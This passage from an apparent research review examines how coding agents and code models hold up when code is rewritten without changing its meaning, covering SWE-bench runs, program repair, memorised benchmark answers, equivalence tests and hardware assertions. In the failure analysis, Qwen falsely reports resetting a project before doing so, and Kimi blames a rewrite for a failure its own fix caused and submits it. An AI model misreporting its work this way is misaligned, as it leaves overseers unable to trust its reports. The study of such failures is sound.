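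They used two agent programs, mini-SWE agent and OpenCode. Mini-SWE agent gives the model only a command line and keeps one continuous record of the work. OpenCode has separate tools for searching, reading and editing, and can hand parts of the job to other agents. They ran each program with four models: Claude Opus 4.5 (from late 2025), Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2.5 and Qwen 3.6-27B. This gave eight agents, or 16 configurations counting the two benchmarks separately, with 17,280 runs in total. All the models ran at temperature 1.0, and each run started in a fresh environment so nothing carried over from the previous one.

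The researchers used only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved at least once. This selection didn't create an artificial drop in success, because they measured success on the unchanged code again. But it excluded tasks that were too hard for Opus, where rewriting might occasionally have helped.

Success fell in 13 of the 16 configurations, and the 95% interval excluded zero in six. If rewriting had no effect, about one interval in 20 would exclude zero by chance, so six of 16 is good evidence of a real effect. In the other three configurations, success rose by less than one percentage point. The largest drop was 6.7 points, for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. The table shows averages over the four models:

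| Agent program | Benchmark | Success on unchanged code | Drop after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE agent | Verified | 89.05% | 1.34 points |
| OpenCode | Verified | 81.20% | 1.88 points |
| mini-SWE agent | Pro | 76.35% | 1.88 points |
| OpenCode | Pro | 79.33% | 3.65 points |

Mahmud and colleagues conclude that the simpler agent program is consistently more robust, but the evidence is fairly weak because they tested only four models. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus accounts for nearly all of the average drop with mini-SWE agent. The other three models fell by an average of about 0.3 points.

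Ranking the models by success rate would have shown almost no effect from the rewriting. In three of the four combinations in the table, the models were in the same order before and after. In the fourth, MiniMax and Qwen swapped places, but they had started only 0.2 points apart.

The models' ranking by robustness changed much more. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen lost 0.2 points with mini-SWE agent, less than any other model, but 5.5 points with OpenCode, more than any other. MiniMax lost 2.7 points with mini-SWE agent and 0.5 with OpenCode. On SWE-bench Pro, Opus lost 6.7 points with mini-SWE agent but the least of the four models with OpenCode. Mahmud and colleagues call this a jagged frontier and argue that robustness is a property of the combination of model, agent program and type of work, not of the model alone.

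Some of the change in ranking is probably noise. With 20 runs in each form on 26 or 28 tasks, each drop could have a standard error of up to about 2.5 points, so even four equally robust models would finish in a different order each time. Qwen's change from 0.2 to 5.5 is less easily explained by chance than MiniMax's change from 2.7 to 0.5. Whether the changes are real or noise, a model that ranks first for robustness in one setup can't be relied on to rank first in another.

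### The cost of the extra work

Rewriting affected cost more consistently than it affected success. Mahmud and colleagues compared only the runs that solved the task, so that long failed attempts couldn't explain the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, cost rose for all eight agents, by 4.0% (Opus with mini-SWE agent) to 22.9% (MiniMax with OpenCode), and every interval excluded zero. On SWE-bench Pro, cost rose by 8.8% to 12.6% with OpenCode and hardly changed with mini-SWE agent.

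The agents mostly spent more on each step instead of taking many more steps. On SWE-bench Verified, the number of steps never rose by more than 9.9%. Opus with mini-SWE agent took 19.8% fewer steps but wrote more than twice as much in each one.

Extra cost can come from longer code rather than confusion. Several of the rewrites copy loop bodies or add code that never runs, and a model that reads longer files costs more even if it understands them perfectly. Consistent with this, Mahmud and colleagues found that agents read more text per step in 13 of the 16 configurations.

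### What the results show about single tasks

Testing eight agents on 54 tasks gives 432 comparisons, each between one agent's results on the unchanged and rewritten forms of one task. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in only 14 of them. Chance alone could produce up to about 22 such results, though probably fewer, because agents solved many of the tasks nearly every time. So the 14 results don't establish that rewriting hurt performance on any particular task.

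Twenty runs of each form are too few for that. Even if an agent solves a task in all 40 runs, the interval for the difference extends 16 points either way, and it can exclude zero only if the success rates differ by about 25 points or more. To detect a fall from 90% to 80% four times out of five, a tester would need about 200 runs of each form. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) comes closer, with 52 runs of each pairing on a single task. It also scores the finished work on a continuous scale, which usually gives more information per run than pass or fail.

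The 432 comparisons are more informative together than individually. Success fell in 144 and rose in 79. If rewriting had no effect, falls and rises should be about equally common, so a split this uneven would be very unlikely.

Three of the 26 tasks account for about two thirds of the 6.7-point drop for Opus with mini-SWE agent on SWE-bench Pro. Success on one of them fell by 50 points, while the other 23 tasks lost about 2.4 points each on average. But the largest change that Mahmud and colleagues report is a 55-point gain after the rewriting, by MiniMax with OpenCode on a task from the plotting library seaborn. Large changes picked out from 432 comparisons will tend to shrink in new runs, because they are partly due to luck.

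The concentration also affects how certain the averages are. Mahmud and colleagues' intervals account for variation between runs on the same tasks, but not for the choice of tasks. If they had calculated the intervals by drawing whole tasks, as the hardware study drew whole circuits, the interval for the 6.7-point drop would extend at least five points either way. The evidence for the drop is strong for those 26 tasks but much weaker for the rest of the benchmark.

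The agent's general success rate can be precise even when single tasks are uncertain. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full runs of a benchmark a tester needs to detect a difference of d between two agents. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, a standard approximation is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d²

where 1.96 sets the significance level at 5% and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. With their median s of 1.5 points, each agent needs nine runs to detect a two-point difference and 36 to detect a one-point difference. Many of the drops in the agent test are about this size, so a comparison of one unchanged run with one rewritten run would have missed them or exaggerated them.

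### How the agents failed

Mahmud and colleagues read the full records of 20 runs, which they chose mainly because the results were unusual or the rewrites seemed likely to have interfered. The records show how rewriting can cause a failure but not how often it does.

Some agents removed the rewrites. MiniMax with mini-SWE agent did this on the web browser qutebrowser before fixing the fault. On the plotting library Matplotlib, Qwen with OpenCode falsely reported several times that it had reset the project before it actually did. Such runs still count as tests on rewritten code, although the agent ended up working on the original, so they make the measured drop smaller.

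Other agents had trouble while searching. On Open Library, an online book catalogue, Opus searched for a keyword from the bug report and found several of the sampler's decoys. On qutebrowser, MiniMax avoided the rewritten core files and looked for the same information elsewhere, which took longer.

Opus sometimes tidied the rewritten code while fixing the fault. On qutebrowser, it simplified the convoluted conditions in several places, and each extra edit risked breaking something. In a run on the testing tool pytest, Kimi made a wrong fix and a test failed. The test involved a piece of text that the sampler had split in two, so Kimi attributed the failure to the split rather than to its own change, and submitted the fix.

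Some of the unstable behaviour came from tasks with conflicting requirements, which produce variation between runs whether or not anyone rewrites the code. One bug report for the forum software NodeBB required a change that would break an existing test, but prohibited altering any tests. Three models kept trying to satisfy both requirements without making progress. In a successful run, the agent met the same conflict, left its fix unchanged and passed.

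### Defects in the two benchmarks

The NodeBB report is a defect in SWE-bench Pro because success depends on which of two contradictory instructions the agent follows. SWE-bench Verified has similar problems on a larger scale. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty tests that reject correct solutions.

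Tests that no correct solution could pass would hardly affect the agent study, because Opus had already solved every task in it. But a test may still accept one correct solution and reject another. If rewriting leads the agent to an equally good fix that the test rejects, the result looks like a loss of robustness. This can also happen in the unchanged runs, so subtracting their results removes part of the error, but not the extra failures that occur when rewriting makes the rejected fix more common.

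The other defect is that models may have seen the tasks in training. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tested this on SWE-bench Verified by giving models a fault report one piece at a time, without access to the code. After each piece, people judged whether the model had produced details of the task that it hadn't yet received. Every model showed clear signs of this on more than 65% of tasks, and on more than 18% it could reproduce parts of the fix or details of the tests. The weaker signs are open to doubt, because a model that knows Django well might guess which file a fault is in, but it is harder to explain reproducing the fix as a guess.

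SWE-bench Pro and similar benchmarks use newer tasks to reduce this problem. Chen, Yang and colleagues consider them too small, and too narrow in the kinds of fault they cover, to fully represent real projects.

### Tests of newer models

Several groups have tested models released after Claude Opus 4.5. On SWE-bench Verified, these seem to be mostly the smaller and cheaper ones. Chen, Yang and colleagues used mini-SWE agent at temperature zero and averaged the results over three rewritten versions of each task:

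| Model | Success on unchanged code | Success after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |

The Gemini figures cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leaks, so they aren't comparable with the other figures. GPT-5.1 and Opus 4.5 were released within a few weeks of each other.

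Even the smallest of these drops, 6.0 points, is probably too large to be noise. If scores vary between runs by about 1.5 points, as Bjarnason and colleagues found for other models, the difference between a single unchanged run and the average of three rewritten ones has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

The drops are also larger than most of those Mahmud and colleagues found, and the rewriting was more drastic. It renamed the project's files, classes and functions throughout, so that Django's `QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`. Renaming alone lowered success by 6.0 to 7.4 points in the three models tested on all 500 tasks, while rewording the fault report lowered it by two points or less. As with other renaming, part of the drop may be due to lost information.

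The agents again did more work. DeepSeek-V4-Flash went from 46 to 100 actions per task. Chen, Yang and colleagues found that over 80% of the extra actions by this model and GPT-5.4-mini were for exploring the code, not editing or testing it.

They also tried GPT-5.4-mini on 110 tasks created after its release, and it solved 17.27% (19 tasks) both before and after the rewriting. They take this as evidence that rewriting doesn't make the tasks harder in themselves. But on SWE-bench Verified, the model solved about a quarter fewer tasks after rewriting. The same drop here would be about five tasks, and chance could easily hide that in a set this small.

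A newer model can also be stable on a narrower task. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) asked GPT-5.4 to judge whether other people's rewrites of code were correct, and found its verdicts largely stable under six kinds of small edit. The model already has the code it is judging, so it doesn't need a long search in which an early difference can grow.

The closest evidence on the strongest models of mid-2026 comes from Zhu and colleagues, who tested agents on finding security flaws rather than repairing reported faults. They ran six combinations of model and agent program, with models including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. Average success fell from 32.8% on the original code to 20.4% on code rewritten in 21 ways that developers commonly use. A language model rewrote the code, and the researchers checked the results by running each project's tests, so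 some variants may have behaved differently from the original in ways the tests missed.

Zhu and colleagues also checked whether the losses persisted over repeated runs. They ran the six rewrites that had hurt GPT-5.6 Sol most within their categories up to nine times each. If those rewrites had ranked worst by chance, the gap should have shrunk with more runs, but it stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points.

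## Code generation, program repair and the question of memorised answers

A model that answers a single prompt has fewer chances to make mistakes than a coding agent, so its failures are easier to connect to the rewritten text. In code generation the model writes a program from a description, and in program repair it corrects a faulty one. In both tasks, as in the agent tests, a model that fails after a rewrite may have only remembered the answer to the original.

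### Rewriting a request for code

The request "Write a function `gap(a, b)` that returns a² − b²" has a prose description, a signature (the function's name and inputs) and a formula, and a tester can rewrite any of the three. In each case, a set of unit tests can grade the programs written for the original and rewritten requests, as in ReCode, so the two programs don't have to look alike.

Rewording the description can change its meaning, as with any paraphrase. Renaming the function from `gap` to `difference` is safer, but the tests must then use the new name, or a correct program will fail.

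An advantage of rewriting a² − b² as (a − b)(a + b) is that algebra can prove the two forms equal. Computer arithmetic rounds, though. For a = 100,000,001 and b = 100,000,000, standard floating-point arithmetic gives 200,000,000 for a² − b² and the correct answer, 200,000,001, for (a − b)(a + b). A model that copies each formula faithfully would produce programs with different outputs, so the tests need a tolerance or small whole numbers. Some identities also have exceptions. For example, x²/x equals x except when x is zero, where x²/x crashes.

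A rewritten formula can also be harder to recognise. "Half of base times height" is the textbook formula for the area of a triangle, and a model could write the usual code for it without working through the formula. "Base times height, minus half of base times height" has the same value, but hardly anyone would write it that way. A model that gets only the first version right may have recognised the formula instead of working through it.

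Chan, Keung and Yang (2025), in *Effectiveness of symmetric metamorphic relations on validating the stability of code generation*, tested ten code-writing models with seven relations on two public datasets. Eight of the models were private, which companies often prefer because a public model might expose their secrets. The relations included changing the prompt's letter case, duplicating the prompt, and paraphrasing it. An inconsistent prediction counted as a violation. Five of the ten models (four private and one public) never violated the letter-case relation.

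That result is reassuring about those five models, but violations by the others would need a closer look, because letter case often matters in a request for code. If the original prompt asks for a function that returns "Yes" and the tester puts the whole prompt in capitals, a model that writes a function returning "YES" has followed its instructions.

Chan and colleagues also used the known answers to separate consistent predictions that were right from those that were wrong. Label-free testing cannot make this distinction, which is its main weakness. They conclude that the relations for letter case, duplication and paraphrase are effective at explaining unstable output.

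### What researchers have tested

Most of the research has covered other tasks. Asgari, De Koning and colleagues (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models*, reviewed 45 studies published between 2019 and September 2024, which used 121 different transformations between them. The table shows where the studies concentrated:

| | Often tested | Rarely tested |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Recognising programs that do the same thing (29% of studies), predicting a function's name (29%) | Program repair (4.5%), malware detection (2%) |
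| Rewrites | Renaming (86.5%), dead code (64.5%), control flow such as loops (58%) | Comments (under 10%), library calls (6%) |
| Models | CodeBERT (15 studies), GraphCodeBERT (12) | GPT-based models (5), CodeLlama (2) |
| Languages | Java (33 studies), Python (19) | JavaScript (5), TypeScript (1) |

Most of the evidence up to 2024 concerns models that classify programs, such as CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT, which typically return a label or a score. It can't be applied to models that write programs, because a repair model has to produce a working patch and can fail in ways that a classifier can't.

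Asgari and colleagues list code generation among the "completely new" tasks that researchers should try. This is partly because they included only studies that modify code, and many tests of code generation reword a description instead. The gap in research on program repair seems real. Only two of the 45 studies covered it, and both tested SequenceR and Recoder, models that only do repair.

### Eight rewrites of the same faulty programs

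Rabbi and Yang (2026), in *HEJ-Robust*, built a repair benchmark from HumanEval-Java-Bug, a set of 164 short Java programs with faults inserted by hand. They applied eight rewrites, one at a time, and got 1,450 rewritten programs. For the three renaming rewrites, they changed one name per program and used language models to find a natural replacement, such as `count` for `temp`. They discarded any case where the rewrite touched the faulty line. In the remaining programs, they marked the line's new position by hand.

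They tested five models, two sizes of PLBART and three of CodeT5, which other researchers had already trained on examples of repairs. Each model wrote ten candidate patches per program, and a program counted as fixed if at least one patch passed all its tests. The table gives the average for the five models:

| Rewrite | Rewritten programs | Fixed before | Fixed after | Change in number fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
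| Renaming a local variable | 100 | 26.6% | 10.8% | −59% |
| Adding a try-catch block | 114 | 28.1% | 19.3% | −31% |
| Swapping the sides of `==` or `!=` | 603 | 26.6% | 23.5% | −12% |
| Exchanging `for` and `while` loops | 142 | 32.0% | 28.6% | −11% |
| Renaming the method | 149 | 30.1% | 27.9% | −7% |
| Adding a line that prints "log" | 173 | 27.7% | 26.4% | −5% |
| Renaming a parameter | 162 | 28.3% | 28.1% | −1% |
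| Reversing a true/false variable | 7 | 22.9% | 25.7% | +13% |

These percentages differ from the published ones, which contain an arithmetic error. The last rewrite applied to only seven programs, but the published success rates for it are 12.5%, 22.22% and 30%. No number of fixes out of seven gives those figures, but 1/8, 2/9 and 3/10 do. Rabbi and Yang seem to have divided the number of fixes by the number of programs plus the number of fixes, and their rates for the other rewrites fit the same pattern. In the corrected figures, the largest drop came from renaming a local variable, which made each model lose between 58% and 63% of its fixes, compared with the published 50% to 57%.

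Rabbi and Yang write in their abstract that performance drops by over half under several transformations. Among the transformations with enough programs for a meaningful result, only renaming a local variable caused a drop that large. They suggest that the models depend on patterns of names from their training, but that doesn't explain why renaming a parameter had almost no effect, since both transformations change a single name and choose the new one in the same way. With a gap this large, it would be worth ruling out an error in one of the two sets of renamed programs, for instance by checking that the known correct patch still works in every program.

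The second-largest drop has a problem too. The paper illustrates the rewrite by turning `int r = f(s);` into

```
try { int r = f(s); } catch (Exception e) {}
```

If `f` raises an error, the original program stops and reports it, but the rewritten one continues without reporting it. `r` also now exists only inside the braces, so any later line that uses it won't compile. The rewrite therefore doesn't preserve behaviour in general, though some programs may have avoided both problems.

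The smaller drops may be mostly noise. Adding the log line reduced the total from 240 fixes to 228 across the five models, and Rabbi and Yang report no repeated runs on the unchanged programs for comparison. PLBART and CodeT5 also date from 2021, and the strongest of the five models fixed only about a third of the programs, so the results are weak evidence about the models people use in 2026.

Rabbi and Yang also scored the patches with CodeBLEU, which measures how closely a program resembles a reference solution. When they renamed a local variable, the number of fixes by PLBART-base fell from 17 to seven, but its CodeBLEU score fell only from 82.11 to 81.91. A patch can closely resemble the correct one and still be wrong, so a tester has to run it.

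### Three explanations for a drop

A model may repair a program but fail to repair a rewritten version that behaves identically. If repeated runs rule out chance, there are at least three possible reasons for the failure.

A model asked to repair a known bug may have memorised the published fix. Open-source projects publish the faulty code, the fix and the tests, and people copy them into blog posts and papers. A model trained on this material could reproduce the fix when given the original code but not when the code looks different. Its score on the original code would then overstate how well it can repair new bugs.

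Alternatively, the model may rely on names and style without having seen the program. If most variables called `total` start at zero, a model that has learned this pattern will find a fault more easily in code that uses the name. This weakness affects both old and new programs, though it is mild when most programmers choose sensible names.

The rewritten code may also be unlike anything people write. De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, cite an earlier study of repair models that found unnatural rewrites caused a significant share of the changed predictions. If a model fails only on code that no programmer would write, the failure may never matter in practice.

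The HEJ-Robust results suggest that not every drop comes from memorisation. People wrote the benchmark's faults by hand, and PLBART and CodeT5 are so old that their original training data probably didn't include the Java versions. If the 59% drop is real, names and style are a more likely cause than memorisation.

### Old bugs, newer bugs and familiar code

De Koning and colleagues looked for memorisation directly by applying the same rewrites to two collections of real Java bugs. Defects4J, which researchers have used for years, has 854 bugs from well-known projects. GitBug-Java has 199 bugs that developers fixed between January and October 2023. The study kept only bugs that can be fixed by changing a single function.

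They used nine rewrites that human judges in earlier work had rated natural, such as replacing a name with a synonym, turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, and moving an `else if` inside a plain `else`. They applied each one everywhere it fitted. This may have made some functions less natural than the ratings suggest, since a programmer might write `b == a` once but probably wouldn't reverse every comparison.

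Each model received ten separate prompts for the original bug and ten for the rewritten one. A prompt contained the faulty function, its documentation, a test it failed and the resulting error report. The Claude and GPT models wrote five patches per prompt, and the open models wrote one. A prompt counted as a success if any patch passed all the tests.

Renaming a function would have stopped the project from compiling, because the rest of the code still called the function by its old name. According to the master's thesis behind the study, de Koning's *Metamorphic Testing for LLM-based Code Repair* (2025), the pipeline restored the old name so that the project would compile and produce an error report. It then put the new name into that report so that the prompt was consistent, and restored the old name in the model's patch before running the tests.

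| Model | Collection | Bugs | Success on originals | Success after rewriting | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Defects4J | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | −4.9 points |
| GPT-4o | Defects4J | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | −4.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Defects4J | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | −5.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Defects4J | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | −8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Defects4J | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | −16.0 |
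| Mistral 7B | Defects4J | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | −6.9 |
| StarCoder2 7B | Defects4J | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | −7.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GitBug-Java | 37 | 68.1% | 68.4% | +0.3 |
| GPT-4o | GitBug-Java | 17 | 50.6% | 52.4% | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GitBug-Java | 15 | 55.3% | 46.7% | −8.7 |

All seven models did significantly worse on the rewritten Defects4J bugs. Results on some individual bugs again changed more than the averages. Claude fixed one bug in the web-page parser Jsoup in all ten runs on the original code, but in none after the rewrite. On GitBug-Java, none of the three changes was statistically significant.

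Part of the drop comes from how the study chose its bugs. The table includes a bug only if the model fixed the original at least once in ten prompts, and the same ten prompts then supply the success rate for the originals. Lucky runs therefore raise the "before" figure but not the "after" figure. If a prompt succeeds with probability p in both forms, the expected rate on the originals that pass this filter is

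p / (1 − (1 − p)¹⁰)

For p = 0.06, this gives 13%, compared with 6% for the rewritten version. StarCoder2 fell from 13.9% to 6.1%, so selection alone could explain almost all of its drop. With ten prompts, the selection effect can't exceed ten points, so at least some of Llama's 16-point drop is real. The selection effect should also be smaller for Claude, because a bug it usually fixes would pass the filter anyway. Choosing the bugs from one set of runs and measuring on another would remove the problem, as it would for the agent that Zhu and colleagues reran on tasks it had already solved.

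De Koning and colleagues then asked whether the drops were larger on code that the model already found familiar. Their measure is negative log-likelihood. For each token xᵢ it equals

−log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gave to that token after reading the ones before it. A token that the model gave a 90% chance scores about 0.1, and one that it gave a 1% chance scores about 4.6. A low average over a file means that little in it surprised the model, as one would expect if the file had been in the training data. The calculation needs the model's probabilities, so it covered only the four open models.

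De Koning and colleagues sorted the bugs into five groups by familiarity. For all four models, the drop was largest in the most familiar group. But for three of them (Gemma, Mistral and StarCoder2), it grew again in the least familiar group, which memorisation doesn't explain. The researchers suggest that the models have low confidence on unfamiliar code, which makes them more sensitive to changes.

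Their abstract says that the drop "strongly correlates" with familiarity, which overstates the result. They calculated rank correlations only for the more familiar half of the bugs, and got 0.30 for Gemma, 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.40 for StarCoder2. The StarCoder2 correlation was not statistically significant. A rank correlation of 0.30 means that familiarity accounts for about 9% of the variation in how the bugs rank by drop. For Llama, which had the biggest drop, the figure is about 3%.

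Familiar code may also show larger drops for reasons other than memory. Plain, conventional code has a low negative log-likelihood even if the model has never seen it. If models also repair such code more often, its success rate starts higher and can fall further. Comparing bugs with similar success rates on the originals would control for this. The measure also covers the whole file that contains the bug, so a low value doesn't show that the model has memorised the correction.

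Gemma's results are consistent with memorisation. The bugs that were most familiar to the model and had large drops came mainly from Lang, Math and Codec, three long-established code libraries. Bugs from the older version of Defects4J also tended to be more familiar and more affected.

The effects of single rewrites are harder to interpret. The nested `else if` was the most consistent cause of trouble for Claude and GPT-4o, while renaming alone rarely hurt any model except Gemma. If a model recognises a published bug mainly by the names in the code, renaming should have been among the most damaging changes. But a model could also recognise the overall shape of the code, which a nested `else if` changes.

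### Comparisons that would separate the explanations

The comparison of old and new bugs comes closest to isolating memory. If the two collections are otherwise alike, reliance on names and style should cause about the same drop in both, and so should unnatural rewriting. Only memory predicts an extra drop on the old bugs, which is

(change on new bugs) − (change on old bugs)

From the table, the extra drop on the older bugs is 5.2 points for Claude and 5.8 for GPT-4o, as would be expected if the models had memorised answers. For GPT-4o-mini it is −2.9, because that model lost more on the newer bugs.

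These figures are very uncertain. Random variation between prompts gives the GitBug-Java averages a standard error of about 2.5 points for Claude and 4 for GPT-4o, before allowing for differences between bugs. The collections also differ, as models can fix few of the GitBug-Java bugs, and Defects4J contains older styles of Java.

It is also doubtful that the newer bugs were new to the models. De Koning and colleagues say in their introduction that GitBug-Java postdates the models' training data. But they later give cut-off dates of October 2023 for the GPT models and about November 2023 for Claude, which would put the whole collection inside the training period. The study may therefore have compared widely copied bugs with less widely copied ones.

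A stronger design would use problems written after a model's training ended and match them to older ones in length, difficulty and style. Chen, Yang and colleagues tried something like this with coding agents, but their set of new tasks was too small to show much. If developers release one version of a model trained before the problems appeared and another trained after, a tester could instead give both versions the same problems. Only the later version could have memorised them, but it may also differ in other ways, so the tester would also need problems that both versions or neither had seen.

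Other comparisons separate the explanations without needing new problems:

| Comparison | If the model remembers the fix | If it leans on names and style | If the rewritten code is too odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites that readers can't tell from ordinary code | Drop on published bugs | Drop on any bugs | Little or no drop |
| Old, awkward code rewritten in an ordinary style | Drop | Gain | Gain |
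| Synonyms compared with meaningless names | Possibly the same drop | Larger drop with meaningless names | Larger drop with meaningless names |

Nearly every published test starts from ordinary code and makes it less ordinary, so all three explanations predict a drop in performance. The second row is useful because its test instead tidies clumsy code published years ago, which should help a model that reads the code but hinder one that recalls it.

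The patches can also contain evidence of memorisation. If a tester renames `total` to `result` and the model's patch refers to `total`, the name did not come from the prompt. The model could have guessed a common name like `total`, but an unusual name that matched the original project would be hard to explain except by memory.

In the body of their paper, De Koning and colleagues call metamorphic testing a diagnostic probe, not a definitive detector of leaked data, and recommend reporting results on both original and rewritten bugs. Reporting both is sensible whatever causes the drop on rewritten bugs. If the rewrites are natural, the rewritten score is a better guide than the original one to how the model would perform on private code, which it can't have memorised.

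### Recognising that two programs are equivalent

Several benchmarks instead show a model both versions of a program and ask whether they do the same thing. SeqCoBench applies a single change to a short Python program, which may or may not alter its behaviour. CETBench applies up to five changes to pairs of solutions to programming-contest problems, and models became much less accurate in its tests. EquiBench covers four languages, including C and the low-level instructions that processors run, and gets its pairs from tools such as compilers.

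In *SCRBench*, Saghatchian, Mahzoun and colleagues (2026) adapted nine of SeqCoBench's changes and applied up to five in a row to 418 Python programs. Five of the changes, such as renaming a variable or adding dead code, preserve behaviour. The other four, such as turning `+` into `-` or `and` into `or`, alter it. This produced 67,658 pairs of programs, of which they used 4,500, half of them equivalent. No pair contains more than one altering change, so it is always clear which change altered the behaviour.

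The model had to say whether two programs were equivalent, identify which type of change had altered the behaviour if they weren't, and list in order the changes that had turned one program into the other. Where several orders would give the same program, any of them counted as correct.

| Model | Equivalent or not | Which change altered behaviour | Full sequence of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 99.7% | 93.5% | 26.8% |
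| GPT-OSS-120B | 98.2% | 97.1% | 39.3% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 94.7% | 54.4% | 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.9% | 22.7% | 3.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 55.5% | 61.1% | 20.0% |

Mistral scored nearly as high as the two leaders in the first column, but that score overstates how well it understands the changes, since it could name the responsible change in only about half of the cases. GPT-4.1-nano scored 55.5% by nearly always answering that the pairs weren't equivalent, which made it correct on 99.3% of the pairs that weren't and 11.6% of those that were. Every fair pair in metamorphic testing is equivalent, so such a model would be useless for judging whether a rewrite was safe.

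Qwen3 did much better when the prompt asked it to reason step by step. Without that request or a worked example, its accuracy on equivalence fell from 98.3% after one change to 79.3% after five, and it named the responsible change in only 43.5% of cases overall. With reasoning, its overall scores rose to 99.6% on equivalence and 93.5% on naming the change. Llama's accuracy still fell with both reasoning and an example, from 78.6% after one change to 60.7% after five.

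The third task was hard for every model, and none got more than 1.1% of the sequences right after five changes. One missing or extra step makes the whole answer wrong, and the prompt doesn't include the number of steps. Programmers reviewing a change rarely have to reconstruct it this way, so the second task seems the better test of understanding.

Even the second task may be easier than judging real changes. Every change that alters behaviour is one of four types described in the prompt, and a model can often find a swapped operator without working out what the program does. Saghatchian and colleagues also acknowledge that the equivalent pairs are equivalent only as far as the tests show.

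A model that recognises two programs as equivalent may still give different answers about them, just as someone who knows that 17 × 24 equals 24 × 17 can still miscalculate one of them. To judge equivalence, a model can compare the programs, find the few places where they differ and check whether each difference matters. It may not need to work out what the rest of the code does. To repair a program, it has to find the fault and write a correction, and it can make mistakes on the code that both versions share.

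The prompt also differs. A repair test gives the model one version of the program at a time, so the model can't compare the rewritten program with the original, and nothing in the prompt indicates that an original exists. Recognising equivalence would help only if the model could turn the unfamiliar version into a familiar one on its own, which is closer to SCRBench's third task than to its first.

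A repair tool can also be stable without recognising that two programs are equivalent. One that always returns the same patch is perfectly stable, and a simple tool that ignores variable names would be unaffected by renaming even if it couldn't compare two programs. To measure how often stable repair and recognition occur together, a tester could ask one model to repair both versions of each program and then, in a separate prompt, to say whether the versions are equivalent. Cases where the model repairs only one version but correctly says that both do the same thing would show that it can recognise equivalence without repairing consistently.

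## Formal specifications, hardware assertions and theorem statements

Unit tests can expose a bad repair, but a formal specification is harder to check because it is the standard that a program, circuit or proof has to meet. A computer can confirm that a specification is well formed and that a program satisfies it, but not that the specification describes what people wanted.

*Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in the Java Modeling Language (JML), which lets programmers attach a contract to a Java method. The contract's precondition limits the inputs, and its postcondition states what must be true of the result. The example method swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. A language model wrote a postcondition that requires only that a lowercase letter produce some capital letter. A verifier, which tries to prove that code meets its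 contract for every allowed input, accepted this postcondition, but a method that turned every lowercase letter into "Q" would also satisfy it. The precondition is wrong too, because it excludes characters such as "+" that the method handles correctly.

Every program satisfies the postcondition `ensures true`, because it requires nothing of the result. Misu and colleagues examined 14,936 contracts that had passed verification, most of them written by language models, and found that 22.7% had no postcondition. Only 35.6% held on most valid runs and also rejected most wrong outputs.

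Specifications suit metamorphic testing in one way, because a computer can sometimes decide whether two of them mean the same thing. A truth table can show whether two logical conditions are equivalent. For theorem statements, a program can at least try to prove each one from the other.

### Hardware assertions

Chip designers describe circuits in languages such as SystemVerilog and add assertions that a simulator or prover then checks. Much of the difficulty lies in stating when each assertion applies. Take this fragment:

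```
if (a) x = y;
else if (b) x = z;
```

The second assignment happens only when `a` is false and `b` is true. Its assertion is therefore `!a && b |-> x == z`, where `|->` means that the right side must hold whenever the left side does. The left side is called the guard.

A model that overlooks the first branch might write `b |-> x == z`, which is too strong. If `a` and `b` are both true, the circuit correctly sets `x` to `y`, and the assertion reports a fault that doesn't exist. An unnecessary condition makes the assertion too weak. The assertion `!a && b && c |-> x == z` never raises a false alarm here, but it doesn't check the cases where `c` is false, and people may not notice the gap.

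*Robustness of LLM-Generated SystemVerilog Assertions to Semantics-Preserving RTL Transformations* (Aditi, September 2026) tested whether models that get such guards right still do so after the circuit code is rewritten without changing its meaning. The circuits came from VERT, a public collection of 20,000 circuit fragments with reference assertions. Aditi kept the fragments with nested or chained `if` statements, removed 1,243 with duplicate assertion names or an unexpected number of assertions, and chose 40 structurally different programs from the remaining 9,157. These contain 295 assignments (the study's "behaviours"), each needing its own assertion.

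Two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, wrote the assertions. The prompt explicitly told them to negate every earlier branch. Each model saw the original circuits and up to three rewritten versions:

- Reordering turned `a && b && c` into `c && b && a`. This was possible in 38 programs, with 280 assignments.
- Renaming replaced signal names with neutral ones such as `id_000`.
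- Redundant parentheses turned a condition like `a && b` into `((a) && (b))`.

An assertion counted as correct if it had the required format and timing, named the right assignment, and had a guard equivalent to the reference. The scoring program used truth tables to check equivalence for conditions with up to 16 basic parts (65,536 rows).

| Model | Rewrite | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | 95% interval for the change | Invariance failure |
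|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Reordering | 70.0% | 67.1% | −10.4 to +2.9 points | 9.7% |
| Qwen | Renaming | 69.8% | 68.8% | −7.3 to +5.2 | 10.2% |
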